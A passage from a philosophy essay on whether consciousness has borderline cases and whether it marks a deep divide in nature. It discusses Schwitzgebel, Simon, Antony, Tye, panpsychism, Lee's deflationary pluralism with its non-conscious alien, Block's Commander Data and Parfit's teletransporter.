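Schwitzgebel defends this further claim by going through the leading scientific and naturalistic theories. According to Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain" theory, a mental state is conscious if enough other processes, such as memory and speech, can use it. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Other theories tie consciousness to flexible kinds of learning. The number of processes, the breadth of availability and the flexibility of learning all vary by degree, and no theory gives us a reason to pick one exact amount as the cutoff.

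A defender of the sharp line could compare consciousness to ice. Water cools gradually and then suddenly freezes, so perhaps the foetal brain develops gradually and then suddenly becomes conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes a little time, during which the water is partly frozen. This is already a problem for anyone who thinks borderline cases are impossible in principle.

Freezing also changes many properties of water at once. You can rest a coin on ice or cut a block out of it. If consciousness arrived like this, we would expect attention, memory, behaviour and brain activity to all change at the same moment. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden changes in the brain are common, as when someone wakes up. But dreamers are already conscious, so waking isn't generally the start of consciousness. He finds no evidence that everything changes at a single moment in foetal development,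 or that a corresponding gap separates two groups of animals.

A defender of the deep divide might say that consciousness arrives suddenly while everything else changes gradually. In that case consciousness would make hardly any difference to what the brain does, and we could not find out by experiment when it had arrived. Few people who think consciousness is a kind of brain activity would want to accept this.

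None of this depends on imagining being a foetus, so it is independent evidence against a large and sudden jump. But it assumes that consciousness consists in, or closely follows, some ordinary brain process. A dualist can reject this and say that a law of nature fixes exactly which physical arrangements produce experience.

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that dualists who think vagueness is a feature of language and not of the world must hold that it is never vague whether a thing is conscious. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, the laws that determine which are conscious must then be so precise that a slight adjustment to one particle could switch consciousness on or off. Goff finds this deeply implausible.

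A dualist could reply that we already accept precise laws in physics. But those laws mostly relate simple quantities such as mass and charge, while hers would have to pick out one arrangement of billions of cells and exclude another that differed by a particle. Such a law is possible, but needing it makes her theory less attractive than it looked when she claimed only that consciousness is something extra.

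Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off that we can't discover. On their view, there is a first moment at which the foetus is conscious, just as there is a hair whose loss makes a man bald. This wouldn't give Strawson the deep divide he wants, since nobody thinks that losing that hair takes a man across a great division in nature. Schwitzgebel suggests that these philosophers ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like an electron's being in its lowest energy state, which has a different kind of sharp boundary.

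### A little consciousness or none at all

People often confuse borderline consciousness with faint consciousness. At the eight-hundredth examination, the foetus might have an experience much dimmer and less detailed than a newborn's, but it would still definitely be conscious, and so not a borderline case.

One can accept that consciousness comes in degrees and still deny that it has borderline cases. Simon takes this position in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017). Like Strawson, he compares consciousness to a light, which is on however dim it is. He accepts that experiences vary in intensity, but denies that this means it can be only partly true that someone is conscious.

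If consciousness comes in degrees, someone who defends a sharp line could say that it starts abruptly but in a tiny amount. This is more plausible than a sudden large change, like water freezing. Schwitzgebel calls it the Luminous Penny View, because someone with one penny definitely has some money, even though she can buy no more than someone with none. He imagines a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot, which then disappears. If a foetus's consciousness began with something like that dot, we wouldn't expect its behaviour to change at that moment.

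His objection is that it is hard to find a creature with only a minimal amount of consciousness. A lizard has good eyesight, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a dot. Ants and snails also have senses that are far from minimal. Chalmers followed this reasoning, looking for the simplest experience in the simplest sensing systems, and got as far as thermostats, a position close to panpsychism. The foetus raises a similar difficulty, since its brain is already very complicated by the time anyone would seriously suggest that it was conscious.

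This objection is weaker than the one about freezing. Human brains do a lot of visual processing unconsciously, so a lizard could have detailed unconscious vision and one faint sensation of warmth. That would be strange, but we know too little about lizards to rule it out. This is probably the best version of the sharp line for someone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain. But the line would fall between creatures that feel nothing and creatures that feel almost nothing, which does little to explain why crossing it should matter so much.

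Degrees can also seem to cause trouble for the view that consciousness has borderline cases. Among men who are definitely bald, some have more hair than others and are closer to the borderline, but it isn't obvious that one definitely conscious state is ever closer than another to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that some words are vague even though their clear cases don't seem to differ in this way. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally to be vehicles, but a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline vehicle. He adds that a less vivid experience, or one that is harder to introspect, might be closer to the borderline, though he prefers not to rely on this.

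### "Conscious" would be an unusual vague word

Lee contrasts "conscious" with "bald". Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. After looking at his head together, they will probably agree that he is a borderline case and lose interest. But suppose they disagree about whether the foetus is conscious at the six-hundredth examination. After reading its complete physical description together, one might still be sure that it feels something, and the other that it doesn't.

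This observation is about how we apply a word when we have all the relevant information, and it doesn't depend on trying to imagine being the foetus. But it can support two conclusions. Perhaps "conscious" isn't vague, or it is vague and we don't know which physical facts its application depends on.

Schwitzgebel prefers the second. He says that if we knew global workspace theory was true, we might learn that information in a workspace of some size X is definitely conscious and information in a workspace of size X − 1,000 definitely isn't. We could then study workspaces of size X − 360 and X − 742, and borderline cases would gradually start to seem familiar. On this account, the doctors lack a theory, and once they have one they might react to the foetus as they did to the bald man.

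Papineau has suggested another way in which the answer might be unsettled. In his story, someone introduces a petroleum product that looks like whale oil and does the same job, and Inuit people wonder whether their word for whale oil applies to it. It does if the word meant anything that looks and burns like whale oil, but not if it meant a chemical kind. There may be no answer, because people's earlier use of the word didn't settle which it meant. Papineau thinks "conscious" may be similarly unsettled between, for example, a type of brain tissue at work and the function that the tissue performs.

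This kind of indeterminacy hardly arises in our series, because the foetus is made of the same sort of tissue throughout. It matters more for a silicon duplicate of a person. Schwitzgebel doubts that the indeterminacy exists, because he thinks examples such as a pinch and a mental image show which property we mean, even if we don't know where its boundaries are. Antony also rejects Papineau's argument in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006).

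### Could any description show us a borderline case?

Schwitzgebel knows of only two sustained arguments against borderline consciousness, one by Michael Antony and one by Jonathan Simon. Both build on the idea that we can't conceive of a borderline case, but one relies on imagination more than the other.

According to Antony, someone who understands a vague word like "bald" can imagine a row of men, from clearly hairy to clearly bald, with gradually less hair and some borderline men in the middle. He argues that we can't do this for conscious states, because we have nothing to vary in the way we vary hair. If we try to vary something like having a point of view, anything that has it is already conscious. If we vary something physical, as we did with the foetus, our concept of consciousness doesn't tell us that consciousness depends on it, since materialists and dualists share the concept.

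Antony considers the objection that we can't conceive of borderline cases only because we can't introspect them. According to Schwitzgebel, Antony replies that this doesn't show that the boundary is vague, and then repeats that imagining the boundary means imagining what states on either side of it are like. His reply therefore depends on what we can imagine, which is the evidence that the debunker attacks.

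Schwitzgebel also thinks that Antony may have shown only that we don't fully understand our own concept. People in 1500 might have supposed that metals ranged continuously from lead to gold, and that nothing could be partly alive. They would have been wrong about both, but they could still talk about gold and living things. Antony suggests that our concept of consciousness might one day become vague, so the two philosophers disagree less than it first appears.

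Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then several familiar theories are false, including versions of physicalism and dualism that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties. This can be an argument against those theories. But someone who is confident that consciousness depends on something complex in the brain can instead conclude that our concept is either vague or mistaken.

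Simon thinks that Antony's condition on vague words is too weak as stated and too strong as intended. He offers a different one:

1. For every borderline case of a word, some description would show a fully competent speaker what makes the case borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable, so nobody can rule out by reasoning from a physical description alone that the creature described is definitely a zombie.
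3. A description that showed a creature to be borderline conscious would rule this out.
4. So no purely physical description can show that a creature is borderline conscious.
5. No description in terms of experience shows it either.
6. So "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon's example of Al, who is five feet ten inches tall, shows what the first step requires. In a room of ordinary-sized European men, anyone who fully understands "tall" can see from Al's height why he is a borderline case. Just saying "Al is borderline tall" would not be enough, because it doesn't explain why he is. Similarly, the complete physical description of our foetus would have to let anyone who fully understands "conscious" see why the foetus is a borderline case, and it can't do that if zombies are conceivable.

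Simon's second step only requires that zombies be conceivable, so the debunking of zombies doesn't undermine it. Hill tried to show that zombies could be impossible even though we can conceive of them. Many physicalists, including Papineau, accept that the gap between our physical and phenomenal concepts makes zombies conceivable. Simon can therefore reach his fourth step without asking anyone to imagine what a borderline experience would be like.

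The fifth step is less secure. Simon considers descriptions of people slowly falling asleep, and Tye's example of someone who listens to quieter and quieter sounds until she no longer knows if she heard anything. Simon says, correctly, that these descriptions are compatible with an exact cut-off that we don't know about. But he admits that he has only surveyed the descriptions philosophers have proposed, and has no general principle that rules out every description of this kind. We would also expect such a survey to find nothing even if borderline cases existed, because any description of how something feels describes something that definitely feels like something. So this step has some of the same weakness as the imaginability evidence.

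Schwitzgebel mainly objects to the first step. Our failure to describe a borderline case so that people can recognise it may show only that we don't understand consciousness very well. Simon partly anticipates this. He allows that we might later develop concepts that let us recognise borderline cases if Russellian monism is true. This is the theory that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that we need to know matter's intrinsic nature to understand consciousness. But it isn't clear why only a Russellian monist could hope for better concepts. A more ordinary physicalist could hope that neuroscience will provide them.

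If a physicalist accepts Simon's argument anyway, "conscious" must pick out one exact physical property from many very similar ones, and Simon admits that he doesn't tell materialists how to identify it. At some step in our series, the foetus would acquire a property that differed by a few molecules from one it already had. The line would be sharp, but we would have no reason to think it marked a more important difference than the line at exactly five grams.

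### A moral argument for a sharp line

Many people think the moral status of fish, foetuses and patients in a vegetative state depends on whether they are conscious. Simon observed in 2017 that whether we can regard them as having borderline moral status probably depends on whether they can be borderline conscious. He returned to the moral stakes in "The Moral Case for the Determinacy of Consciousness", a chapter in *The Importance of Being Conscious* (2026), edited by Lee and Pautz.

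One way to argue from morality to a sharp line is to claim that there must always be a definite answer to whether a being matters, and that a being matters only if it is conscious. Someone could make this argument without imagining being a foetus, but she would have to defend both premises, and the debunker will suspect that people believe them because of how sympathy works. If our sympathy switches on when we imagine an experience, moral status could seem all-or-nothing too. A moral argument is independent evidence for a sharp line only if its premises have some support besides this feeling.

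### Tye's two kinds of consciousness

Tye distinguishes ordinary consciousness from what he calls consciousness*, a bare what-it's-likeness that has no content. He concludes that every basic particle has consciousness*, so on his view it does not first appear at any step in the series.

Papineau explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that, on Tye's theory, particles pass consciousness* on to what they make up only when they form representations that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. A woman reaching for an apple has such representations, but a rock doesn't. Tye compares this with a play. Even if every act is elegant, whether the whole play is elegant depends on how the acts fit together.

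In our series, the particles in the egg have consciousness* from the start, and the foetus as a whole receives it when its brain has sufficiently poised representations. But Tye admits that it can be vague whether representations are sufficiently poised. Papineau therefore objects that any exact moment at which the foetus receives consciousness* would be as arbitrary as the lines Tye criticises physicalists for needing. Schwitzgebel reads Tye as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right arrangement, and so whether it is conscious. On that reading, Tye avoids the arbitrary line but accepts borderline conscious animals, and it is hard to see what he gained by adding consciousness* to every particle.

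Tye's theory also gives no independent support to the sharpness claim. He thinks consciousness must be sharp in some respect because we can't conceive of a borderline case, and Papineau used Nagel's footnote to explain away that same evidence.

### Consciousness all the way down

Panpsychists often use a gradual series to argue for their view. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, call this the continuity argument and find versions of it in William James and W. K. Clifford. Humans developed from simpler things without any supernatural break. Unless panpsychism is true, consciousness must have switched on at some point, in something barely more developed than what came before. But foetal growth and evolution are so gradual that no such point seems plausible, so the argument concludes that consciousness was there from the beginning.

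The argument leaves out the borderline zone. A physicalist can agree that there was no such moment and say that the foetus became conscious gradually, as a boy becomes a man. To rule this out, the panpsychist must show that consciousness can't be borderline, and if her only reason is that nobody can imagine a borderline case, the debunker's objection applies to her too. Panpsychists have other arguments, and Roelofs and Buchanan regard the "explanatory" one as the most influential. If consciousness is a fundamental property that physics can't explain, it is simpler to suppose that consciousness accompanies the other fundamental properties than that it appears only in certain complicated organs. This argument doesn't use a gradual series or a claim about borderline cases.

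Roelofs and Buchanan try to identify exactly what most people find incredible about panpsychism. They describe a pattern they call the Great Chain of Being intuition. We are sure that wide-awake adults are conscious, and fairly sure about mammals, birds and people who are dreaming. We don't know what to say about fish, flies, foetuses and sleepwalkers. We think trees, bacteria and embryos almost certainly aren't conscious, and we are certain that rocks aren't. This pattern ranks things by how likely we think they are to be conscious. It leaves open whether people think a fly could be a borderline case or just don't know if it feels anything.

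Roelofs and Buchanan don't think this pattern is mere prejudice. We can give reasons for thinking rocks aren't conscious, for example that they don't learn or pursue goals. But if someone asks why learning is a sign of consciousness, we will probably say that the things we consider conscious tend to learn and the others don't. The judgements support one another, and nothing outside the pattern clearly supports them all. A set of judgements like this could be mistaken as a whole, but Roelofs and Buchanan reject simply dismissing it.

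They prefer two ways of reconciling it with panpsychism. A panpsychist can say that very few large things are conscious, so a rock isn't, though its particles are. This reduces the conflict without removing it, since most people don't think particles are conscious either. Or she can say that our intuitions have only ever been about certain forms of consciousness. People who say that a tree isn't conscious may then be right that it lacks anything like an animal's experience, and wrong only if they mean that no part of it has any experience at all.

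The second proposal would move the line that people care about. Roelofs has elsewhere used "intelligent subject" for roughly the beings we intuitively regard as conscious and, as Schwitzgebel notes, acknowledges that the term is vague. So even if everything in our series from egg to newborn were conscious in the panpsychist's sense, the foetus could still pass through a stage at which it was neither definitely an intelligent subject nor definitely not one.

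## An alien whose inner states do the work of consciousness

A gradual series may show that the line between conscious and non-conscious beings is blurred, but it is little help in judging how deep the line is. An egg and a newborn differ in thousands of ways besides consciousness. Comparing two beings whose minds work in much the same way, only one of which is conscious, would help show how much consciousness itself adds.

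Lee describes such a pair, a human and an alien. Suppose the alien is about to cross a busy road. It sees a gap in the traffic, hears a bicycle bell behind a parked van, remembers a near miss last week and steps back onto the kerb. Its brain combines information from its senses and memory, as ours does, but has no neurons. It might use waves of pressure in a network of fluid-filled tubes instead. Suppose also that the alien isn't conscious.

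Most people will feel that a deep gulf separates us from this alien. Lee argues that if physicalism is true, there is no such gulf. This goes further than debunking the depth claim, because it gives physicalists a reason to think the claim is false.

### Commander Data

Lee's alien is based on an example in the philosopher Ned Block's paper *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). Block borrows Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and redefines him so that, for every mental state that common sense recognises in us, Data has a state with the same ordinary causes and effects. For example, if Data sees rain, he looks for an umbrella.

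Beyond that, he need not resemble us. His brain might consist of silicon chips, and he needn't obey psychological laws that people discovered only in the laboratory. One such law is that the stronger a stimulus is, the more it has to change before we notice. We see the difference when someone lights a second candle in a dark room, but not when someone lights one in a bright office. Data might notice both equally well.

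Block thinks Data's resemblance to us gives us a reason to believe he is conscious, but one that further discoveries could cancel. Suppose we found that the state that plays the part of pain in Data is a kind of process that regulates the pituitary gland in us and that we never feel. We would then have less reason to think he felt anything. To rule out such clues, Block stipulates that Data's mechanisms resemble ours only in ways that a toaster's do too. He concludes that we have no ground for a rational belief about whether Data is conscious, and no idea what such a ground would be like.

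Block argues that consciousness could help to cause our behaviour even if something else causes the same behaviour in Data. He is replying to the argument that Data must be conscious because the same effects have the same causes, our experiences help to cause our behaviour, and Data behaves as we do. Block compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid is essential to the second machine, but it doesn't follow that there is any fluid in the first.

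Block leaves it open whether Data is conscious, whereas Lee stipulates that his alien isn't. Some physicalists have reason to accept that such a being is possible. In their *Introduction* to a collection on Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar explain that Block tentatively favours the view that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character. They point out that this view implies that Data has no experiences, which is in tension with saying that we have no ground for belief either way.

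### Deflationary pluralism

Lee calls a state consciousness-like if it plays roughly the role that consciousness plays in humans. A being is quasi-conscious if it has such a state and the state is just as significant as consciousness. On the common-sense view, only conscious beings meet this second condition. According to deflationary pluralism, non-conscious beings could meet it too, because consciousness is one of a family of similar properties that are all about equally significant.

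Unlike a strong illusionist, a pluralist can accept that we are conscious. She can also accept that consciousness is highly significant. She denies only that it is far more significant than any other property.

Significance could mean several things. Lee distinguishes how natural a property is, what it contributes to knowledge, and how much it matters morally. He concentrates on naturalness, which is what the depth claim is about. The view then comes in three versions, according to which properties belong to the family:

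- Slightly different boundaries: a property that applies to almost the same beings as consciousness is just as significant.
- Different levels of description: a broader or more detailed account of how the human mind works picks out a property that is just as significant.
- Alien realisations: a mechanism unlike ours that does similar work is just as significant.

To illustrate the first version, Lee supposes that lobsters are barely conscious. He then imagines people whose word "conscious" works like ours, except that it doesn't apply to lobsters. They agree with us that boiling lobsters alive is wrong if lobsters feel conscious pain. But in their sense of the words, lobsters don't feel conscious pain, so they may boil them. On the common-sense view, their concept misses something important that lobsters share with us, while the pluralist thinks their boundary is as reasonable as ours.

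Lee expects most physicalists to accept this version on reflection, since a tiny change in a complex physical property is unlikely to make it much less significant. But someone who believes in a deep divide could accept it too, because a divide can be deep even if a small shift in its boundary doesn't matter. The other two versions are a greater threat to that belief because they concern properties that differ more than slightly from consciousness.

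On the second version, there may be no privileged level at which to describe what is happening in the woman waiting at the kerb. We could say that information is widely available in her brain, say that a certain kind of synchronised firing makes it available, or list the neurons involved. Each description picks out a different property, and the alien shares only the first. If consciousness is the second property, the pluralist says the first and third are about as significant as it is.

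On the third version, consciousness may stand out from everything else in the human brain, but a different property could stand out just as much in the alien. Similarly, Mont Blanc can be the highest mountain in the Alps even if another continent has one equally high. So a remarkable discovery about human neurons would count against the second version but might not count against the third.

### An observer without experiences

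Lee's main argument is roughly this:

1. If physicalism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. Such a property has a nature that introspection doesn't reveal to us.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So if physicalism is true, someone who knows that nature from the outside is better placed than we are to judge how significant consciousness is.
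5. From the outside, the alien's state looks just as significant as consciousness, although it is a different property.
6. So if physicalism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism.

The first premise is just what Lee means by physicalism, which is the reductive kind. Most physicalists accept the second premise, but some would reject it because they think we can work out what consciousness is by reflecting on what the word means. They might conclude, for example, that it is whatever state plays a certain role in producing behaviour.

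The better-placed observer in the fourth step needn't be conscious. It could be an extremely intelligent scientist from another planet who has no experiences and has never looked inward. Its knowledge of minds is entirely theoretical, but it knows every detail of the human and the alien at the kerb.

Lee doubts that the scientist would find a special glow in the human that the alien lacked. The scientist would see that both combine sights, sounds and memories, select some of this information for further use, and then step back from the road. It would also see that the human's brain does this with neurons and the alien's with fluid. That is a real difference, but nothing in the scientist's account seems to make it one of the deepest in nature.

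People who trust the divide intuition can reverse the argument and say that consciousness is obviously deep, so whatever physical property turns out to be consciousness must be deep too. Lee calls this a top-down approach. He prefers to work bottom-up, examining the physical property and revising our opinion of consciousness if the property turns out to be less special than we thought.

Suppose a woman inherits a ring whose stone her family has always called rare, and a jeweller tells her the stone is glass. It would be odd for her to reply that the stone is certainly rare, so the glass must be rare too. But she can still treasure the ring because it was her grandfather's. The bottom-up approach is very plausible for claims about what the ring is, but much less plausible for claims about why it matters to her.

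Lee considers an example that seems to favour the top-down approach. In Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* novels, a golden dust is in some sense the basis of consciousness, and the heroine, Lyra, tries to stop it from leaking out of the world. It would be perverse for her to decide that consciousness can't be worth saving if it is only dust. Lee answers that readers naturally imagine the dust producing consciousness rather than being it. The story therefore suggests dualism, and if dualism were true, a bottom-up approach would confirm that consciousness is deep.

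### What makes a complex property natural

The third premise could be false if a property's naturalness were a further feature beyond its physical definition. Consciousness might then be far more natural than the alien's state, and the scientist could know both definitions perfectly without noticing the difference. Lee needs a theory of naturalness that rules this out.

He assumes that some groupings are better than others. Two electrons are more alike than an electron and a banana, whatever anyone's interests are. Without objective similarities of this kind, the depth claim would fail immediately, and so would the claim that gold is a deeper category than things in a drawer.

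On one theory, from the philosopher David Lewis, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the most basic physical properties. Many philosophers find the results implausible. A definition of "tree" in terms of particles would be immensely long, while "is either an electron or exactly three metres from a proton" is quite short. Yet trees have far more in common than the things that fit the second description.

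Some philosophers respond that facts about which complex properties are more natural are basic facts, which nothing else explains. Lee has several objections:

- The idea fits badly with physicalism, which was supposed to explain complex things in terms of simpler ones.
- If a scientist with complete physical knowledge couldn't detect this naturalness, it is hard to see how we could.
- Natural properties are supposed to be useful in causal explanations, and which explanations work presumably depends on the physical facts.
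- Basic facts would probably be exact, but it is hard to believe in an exact fact about whether being a labrador is more natural than being a rhododendron.

The second objection is a particular problem for using this idea to defend the depth claim. Even if consciousness had a naturalness we couldn't detect, our sense that consciousness is deep wouldn't be a response to that naturalness.

Lee suggests that a complex property is natural to the extent that it helps to explain things causally. Being a tree is fairly natural on this account, because it helps to explain why something has leaves, why it fell on the shed and why it was full of beetles. Our scientist could in principle work out from the physical facts how much each property explains.

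It would then have to compare consciousness with neighbouring levels of description. A broad description of the brain covers more creatures, while a detailed one gives more information about each. Lee doubts that there is a correct way to weigh breadth against detail, or that the balance between them would make one level stand out. This supports the second version of pluralism. In support of the third, he points out that the alien's inner state presumably explains about as much of the alien's life as consciousness explains of ours. To explain why the alien stepped back from the road, for example, we should look at the waves in its tubes.

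Lee admits that this part of the argument is brief, and that a proper answer would require a complete account of what happens in the brain during experience. A more basic problem, he adds, is that how much a property explains depends on what we want explained, and perhaps no topic is objectively more worth explaining than another. If so, we can't rank properties objectively by their explanatory power. But this wouldn't support the depth claim, because we would also lose the best reason for thinking that any complex property is more natural than another.

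The most serious difficulty may be one that Lee mentions only in a footnote. He says that when he thought of consciousness as significant, he didn't have its explanatory power in mind. He could imagine it having that significance even if it caused nothing. Someone who shares this thought can agree that the alien's state explains as much as consciousness does, and still say that this is irrelevant to whether the state is as significant.

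Lee answers that if explanatory power is the only workable account of naturalness for complex properties, people who hold the common-sense view will have to defend the importance of consciousness on those terms or give up. This seems a fair challenge to physicalists. A dualist can ignore it, but a physicalist who says that the depth of consciousness has nothing to do with being basic or explaining anything still has to say what that depth consists in.

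### Perhaps the alien is conscious after all

The simplest way to resist the example is to say that anything that works as we do is conscious, whatever its parts are made of. The alien is then conscious, and nothing follows about how deep the divide is. Lee calls this view superficialism.

His reply starts from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's point that we are sure a human baby is conscious, although it works nothing like an adult. It makes no plans and wouldn't know how to react to an oncoming bus. So if both the baby and Commander Data are conscious because of how they work, they must share the feature that makes them conscious. That feature might be extremely abstract, and a bumblebee or even a smartphone might have it too. Consciousness would then extend much further than most people believe, and it would be doubtful whether such a minimal property could be so significant.

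A superficialist might say that Data is conscious for one reason and the baby for another. But then conscious beings would have little in common, which fits poorly with the belief in a deep divide. Lee compares consciousness on this view to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Once people knew this, it was partly a matter of wording whether to say that jade comes in two kinds or that there was never really any such thing as jade.

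The pluralist can say that the baby and Data each resemble a human adult in a different way, and that the two resemblances are equally significant even if only one of them amounts to consciousness. Lee finds this view more attractive than the idea that smartphones might be conscious.

Superficialists may have a better option than Lee allows. The baby and Data might share a property that the phone lacks, such as making information widely available within a system. But the pluralist could then describe a second alien that falls just short of having this property and crosses the road by some other method. For almost any way of working that a physicalist identifies with consciousness, another would probably do a similar job.

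### Truth and its near neighbours

John Hawthorne objects that the bottom-up approach proves too much. Lee explains the objection by supposing that truth is a complex relation between sentences and the world. We could alter its definition slightly to get a similar relation, truth*. Most true sentences are also true*, but so are a few false ones. Someone looking at the two definitions from the outside might see no reason to prefer one to the other.

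But if a man hears that his hair is on fire, he wants to know whether this is true, not whether it is true*. Hawthorne thinks the man is right to care about truth, although only people who use the concept of truth can see why. If so, using a concept must sometimes let people see that it is important, and we might see the importance of consciousness in the same way.

Lee replies that each concept would need its own investigation, and that nobody has explained how this insight from the inside is supposed to work. If a property's significance depends on its definition, it is hard to see how knowing the definition could put someone in a worse position to judge that significance.

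A more direct answer may also be available. An observer who cared about nothing could still notice that people who act on true beliefs tend to put out fires, whereas people who act on beliefs that are merely true* sometimes pour water on a head that isn't burning. So an outside observer can detect the difference between truth and truth*, at least when it affects what happens. When it never affects anything, the man has no obvious reason to prefer truth. But the human and the alien both get safely across the road, so the observer sees no similar failure in the alien. Hawthorne could object that this answer relies on the concepts in question, since we describe the observer as noticing what is true, not what is true*. That may be so, but the problem would apply to all inquiry and wouldn't help the case for consciousness in particular.

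### What only a conscious being could know

A more natural objection is that the scientist has never had an experience and so lacks what it needs to judge, like a deaf critic reviewing a concert from the score.

Lee thinks this misses the point. If consciousness is a complex physical property, having it doesn't tell us what it is, any more than having a liver makes someone an expert on livers. The deaf critic does lack something, but physicalists and dualists disagree about what. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact. Block replies that she gains a new concept of a property she already knew about, and so a new way of thinking about a familiar fact. If he is right, our unconscious observer, like Mary before she leaves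 the room, is missing a way of thinking about consciousness, not a fact about it.

A defender of the divide could say that the new way of thinking reveals the importance of consciousness, but the alien may say the same about its own state. If its inner states play the same role as ours, it presumably thinks about them in some direct way of its own, and it may be just as convinced that they are like nothing else in the universe. It might wonder whether humans have anything comparable. By supposition, the alien isn't conscious, so its conviction doesn't come from acquaintance with consciousness. Someone who relies on our conviction must explain why it is much better evidence in our case than in the alien's.

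A defender of the deep divide can reply that we are acquainted with our experiences, while the alien only has states that resemble acquaintance. This reply is consistent, and a dualist may have good reason to give it. But if acquaintance is a complex physical relation, the pluralist will ask what makes it deeper than the alien's version.

Another response accepts that physicalism leads to deflationary pluralism and gives up physicalism. In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) argues from the significance of consciousness that it can't be reduced to anything else. If physicalism and the depth claim can't both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of physicalism and 90 per cent confident of the depth claim therefore has to lower at least one of those figures. The conflict alone doesn't determine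 which, so rejecting physicalism remains an option.

Lee warns that a premise about the significance of consciousness may beg the question if people believe it only because they have imagined the difference between conscious and unconscious beings from the inside. If the depth claim rests only on the sense of depth, and Papineau or Chalmers has roughly the right explanation of that sense, it seems more reasonable to lower the 90.

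### Is the alien right to believe that a bicycle is coming?

Consciousness might be special because only conscious beings can have reasons. When we explain why a woman stepped back from the road, we usually say that she heard a bell and concluded that a bicycle was coming. This gives a cause and also shows that stepping back was sensible. If this kind of explanation applied only to conscious beings, consciousness would have a role that the alien's pressure waves couldn't fill. Lee takes this objection seriously and credits the philosopher Declan Smithies with a forceful defence of it.

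The idea that only conscious states can be reasonable or unreasonable has some initial support. After a fairground ride, your brain's balance system registers that you are still spinning. This is wrong, but nobody would call the system unreasonable. We don't usually praise or criticise unconscious processes for their reasoning, even when we describe them as carrying information.

But the balance system differs from the alien in other ways. It can't weigh one piece of evidence against another, and it keeps misleading you even when you remind yourself that you are standing still. The alien can weigh evidence and revise its judgments. When it hears the bell, it considers whether the sound could have come from a shop door and looks round the van to check. Perhaps the balance system has no reasons because it can't do such things, not because it lacks consciousness.

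Lee points out that the alien's beliefs about its surroundings could be just as reliable as ours. Some philosophers think a justified belief must also be related in the right way to the believer's other mental states. But the alien could meet many conditions of that kind too, since its states are connected in much the same way as ours. To deny that its belief about the bicycle is justified, we may have to insist that justification simply requires consciousness.

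He adds that we may be generalising too quickly from our own case. If a woman had no conscious experience of the blue cup on her desk, she probably wouldn't be justified in believing it was there, because humans normally learn about cups through conscious sight. It doesn't follow that every possible creature must learn about them that way.

Those who think reasons require consciousness can still say that this is a basic truth about reasons. Lee sees no incoherence in denying it. He also thinks we ordinarily consider conscious contact with the world a better source of knowledge because it seems completely different in kind from anything a zombie could have. If so, consciousness's special role in justification rests on the depth claim and can't independently support it.

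### Parfit's teletransporter

Lee models his view on what Parfit says about personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a machine that scans his body and destroys it, then sends the information by radio to Mars. Another machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. The person who steps out on Mars remembers Parfit's life and has his character and plans. Is he Parfit, or has Parfit died, leaving someone just like him?

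Parfit denies that the question must have a deep answer, though most people feel that it must, because they think of death as a light going out. He thinks a person's life consists of a body, a brain, a series of thoughts and experiences, and the relations between them. We already know all of that about the traveller. The man on Mars has a new body, and his mental life continues the old one. There is no further fact to discover, such as whether a soul made the journey.

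Parfit calls such a question empty because, as with the half-replaced audio system, an answer would only settle how to use our words.

Parfit also argues that what we care about in survival can be present even when identity isn't. Suppose the machine on Mars builds two copies of him by mistake. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other, so it seems that neither is. But each is related to Parfit exactly as a single copy would have been. If one copy would have been about as good as survival, it is hard to see how a second could make the result as bad as death. Parfit concludes that the psychological connections matter, and that identity matters much less than we thought.

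The alien is like one of these copies, which isn't Parfit but has what matters in being him. The alien isn't conscious, but it has a state just as significant as consciousness. In both cases, the underlying facts don't seem to be the kind that could create a deep divide.

The question whether a lobster is conscious might then be empty too. Lee follows the metaphysician Theodore Sider in distinguishing an empty question from one that has no definite answer. Suppose a country's law defines a mountain as a hill at least 2,000 feet high. A hill of 1,999 feet is definitely not a mountain, but a surveyor who already knows its height learns nothing about the landscape from being told so. Similarly, "conscious" might have an exact boundary, with the lobster definitely on one side of it, even if someone who knew every physical fact about lobsters had nothing important left to learn. So deflationary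 pluralism is compatible with the sharpness claim, though Lee says it makes vagueness more likely, because "conscious" might not definitely refer to any one of several equally natural properties, as Papineau suggests.

Block worries that we could never find out whether Data is conscious. He may be right, but if Data's states are as significant as ours either way, our ignorance would matter less than it seems to. Some disputes about which brain process is consciousness could also be partly empty. If synchronised firing and the wide availability of information were equally good candidates, we might know everything important about both and still argue about which one to call consciousness.

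Lee thinks pluralism would also remove one source of puzzlement about physicalism. Any physical property of the brain belongs to a large family of similar properties, so it seems arbitrary that one of them should be consciousness and the others not. This is no longer puzzling if consciousness isn't so special compared with the others. He accepts that it would still be hard to understand how any of these properties could be an experience.

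He notes two differences between his view and Parfit's. Parfit was concerned only with the practical and moral importance of identity, whereas a pluralist might be concerned with how natural consciousness is or what it contributes to knowledge. Parfit also thinks that psychological continuity and connectedness are what really matter, so someone who stops caring about identity knows what to care about instead. The pluralist doesn't claim that any other property has the outstanding significance we mistakenly gave to consciousness.

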